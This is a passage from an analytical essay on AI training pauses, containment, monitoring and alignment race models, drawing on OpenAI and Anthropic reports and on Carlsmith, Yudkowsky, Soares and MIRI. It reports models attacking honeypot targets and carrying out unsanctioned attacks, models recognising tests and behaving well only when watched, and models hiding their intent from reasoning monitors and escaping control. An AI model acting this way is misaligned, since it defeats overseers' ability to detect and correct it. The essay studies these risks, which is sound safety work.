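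In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But in a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, which, if true, makes it a rarer kind of pause.

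By December, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or public release. It had also agreed to let four outside groups examine its work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behavior. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. These reports could show whether the changes work as well as OpenAI believes, which its own accounts can't settle.

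### Whether the models became safer

Most of these changes improved the container, but some of the time also has to go into alignment.

There is some evidence that the extra time helped. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and built a honeypot, a simulated setting with tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, after a reviewing system refused Astra permission for an action, Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout Astra's development, from the data in its early training to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning.

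The drop from 56% to zero is large, but it doesn't rule out a low rate of misbehavior. If OpenAI had run 100 independent tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the 1,200 agents that used the message board in July would make about 36 attempts. The honeypot was also modeled on a failure OpenAI already knew about, and in different simulations run by AISI, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If the reports about GPT-6.1 are right, the improvement did not carry over reliably even to Astra's immediate successor. OpenAI seems to have fixed a particular pattern of behavior, but it is much less clear that it fixed the underlying tendency.

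AI systems may be able to speed up this work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers, AI agents that do research on AI, mitigated ten target failures. Such agents could raise M, the rate at which alignment arrives in the race model, because human researchers are few and slow. However, failures that someone has already identified are easier to address, because the agents have a specific target and can measure whether it has gone away. With a superintelligence, the worst failure may be one that nobody has thought to target.

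OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a rule for when a pause should end. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a goal, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of AI capability. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

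Requiring a safety case would help prevent a pause in which nothing changes, because developers would have to show what they learned or repaired before going on. The case doesn't itself align a system, and the requirement works only if a case can fail. A company that judges its own safety case has an obvious reason to find it convincing, so much depends on how much power outside reviewers have to object.

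OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, which is far too short for alignment research. If M is 0.1 a year, the chance of solving alignment in that time is about 0.7%. The pauses were mainly for repairs, so they shouldn't be judged by whether they solved alignment. The time that matters for research is the whole period, including ordinary working weeks, in which people can study these systems and survive their failures.

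### The pressure to use the time for capability

A pause hurts the developer every day it lasts, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change has a serious justification, because a careful company that stops doesn't remove the danger from those that continue. But a company that follows this rule is least likely to pause when the race is close, which is also when everyone has the strongest reason to cut corners.

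Competition also affects smaller decisions, such as how strict monitoring should be. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Monitors also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately strict, has since tuned them to interrupt less, and planned to do the same with Astra's. Some loosening is sensible, because people start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. But users notice needless interruptions more readily than breaches that a stricter setting would have caught, which favors looser settings over time.

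In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. As such safeguards go longer without a failure, this argument becomes more convincing, and developers will trust the safeguards to contain more capable models. A late failure may therefore be worse than an early one, as the climber argument implies.

OpenAI has asked for common rules partly so that cautious developers are not put at a disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the company's proposal of 30 November. The industry would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI said its own pause in September had put it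 at a competitive disadvantage.

The proposal has large gaps. OpenAI doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an earlier OpenAI policy paper, called for government interventions that "shift incentives" but left concrete proposals on pace for later.

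In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two", which is far more than 25 days. The value of that time depends on how fast the research is going. If M is 0.1 and nothing escapes in the meantime, the chance of solving alignment is about 10% within one extra year and 18% within two. If M is 0.5, under the same condition, the chances are about 39% and 63%.

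A single company, or even a single country, would struggle to get that much time on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

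Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that restraint is worth pursuing anyway, because safety work takes time even if AI systems do most of it. He thinks that even limited or temporary success in slowing development could make a significant difference. At a minimum, he wants people to create the means now to slow down later if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

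Carlsmith also argues that the incentives may be less hopeless than they look. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither side rushes. You have a reason to rush if your rival is going to, but if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, to which the AI race is often compared, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by rushing whatever the other side does.

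Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you and winning the race safely is worth 1. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5. Holding back together comes with a 90% chance of survival, so it is worth more than rushing alone if you value the shared outcome at more than about 0.56. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise can change that choice. Carlsmith concedes that this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger and rushes regardless. He also warns that an international regime strong enough to enforce restraint could concentrate power dangerously.

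Events in 2026 partly confirmed the worry about capability. OpenAI accepted delays to its research and kept a finished product off the market, so competition did not decide everything. But its pauses mostly followed an incident, lasted days or weeks, and left much of its other work running. Between the first and last pauses, it released Astra, which it described as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. The barriers had to improve during those months just to give the same protection.

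### The first system that could win

Even if all the time gained goes into safety work, the lessons could stop applying when they are needed most. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). While an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, people can survive its failures and correct them. They expect that a system will eventually be able to overpower humanity if it tries. All the earlier evidence will come from systems that could not, so people will face a new problem and have to solve it on the first attempt.

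Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been associated with Yudkowsky and Soares, agree that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from failure. They add that developers have not solved even much easier problems. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' best efforts.

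This problem gets worse when models can distinguish tests from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes has become more common. A system that can do this might behave well in every honeypot because it recognizes the test. This could be deliberate deception, but it could also happen because training rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests. In either case, developers would see the same results as they would from an aligned system.

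Monitoring could reveal the difference if models wrote down what they were really doing. In July the agents were quite open about what they were doing, but this may not last. OpenAI found in earlier research, quoted by The Next Web, that penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can "cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Monitoring improved more than any other tool during 2026, but it may be among the first to weaken with stronger systems.

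One reply is that early systems may stay weak long enough for people to learn a good deal from them. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* compares the first general AI to the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, rather than to Trinity, the first test of a nuclear bomb. Such an AI would be an obvious breakthrough but, with proper care, not immediately dangerous. The comparison stops being useful once the AI can recognize an experiment, because it might then behave differently when tested, which a reactor does not do.

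Some lessons depend very little on what the AI is like. For example, alerts need to reach somebody who can stop a run, and the stop command needs to work independently of each research team's software. A stronger AI may defeat both measures, but its developers would still be better off with them. Other lessons, such as which training made Astra leave the honeypot's targets alone, depend heavily on how a particular kind of model responds to training. These lessons are the most likely to fail with a system that can see a real chance of success.

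Earlier systems can also help with the research. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research helps a lot, and he disagrees with people who would give up on technical safety work and campaign only for restraint. But these systems may be misaligned too, so people have to check their work. Checking is easier while the systems are weak and people can test the results, such as a software patch or a method that removes a known failure.

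The race model can include the doubt about transfer as s, the chance that an alignment method that works on contained systems also works on the first system that could win. The chance of a good outcome is then s times the chance that alignment comes first. If s is zero, the box only postpones the failure. With M and L both at 0.1, alignment comes first 50% of the time, so if s is 50%, the chance of a good outcome is 25%. Halving L with a better box raises it to 33%. Raising s to 75% instead, perhaps by testing methods in more varied and realistic conditions, raises it to 38%.

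Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no run of good results with weaker systems can guarantee that s is high. Their argument would make contained time worthless only if it showed that s is close to zero, and it doesn't. More of the evidence from the last system people studied will still apply to the first dangerous one if the step in capability between them is small. Even a small step could matter, though, if it first gives the AI a realistic chance of winning. For this reason, the argument is strongest against treating the good behavior of earlier systems as grounds for releasing a new one or connecting it to more of the world.

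Lessons about containers may not carry over to stronger systems either. OpenAI now tests its barriers by having its strongest models attack them, which shows whether the barriers hold against those models. But the first system able to break through would be stronger than any that had attacked the barriers before.

Scher and colleagues conclude that people should not build such a system until they have solved the critical alignment problems, which might take decades. Their proposal also buys time, but it does so before there is a dangerous system that could escape. Researchers would have only weaker systems to study, and Carlsmith worries that the most extreme bans would block some of the research that the time is for. The best systems to contain and study would be the most capable ones that are still clearly too weak to win. Developers would have to identify that limit before they crossed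 it, using tests that the models may increasingly recognize as tests.
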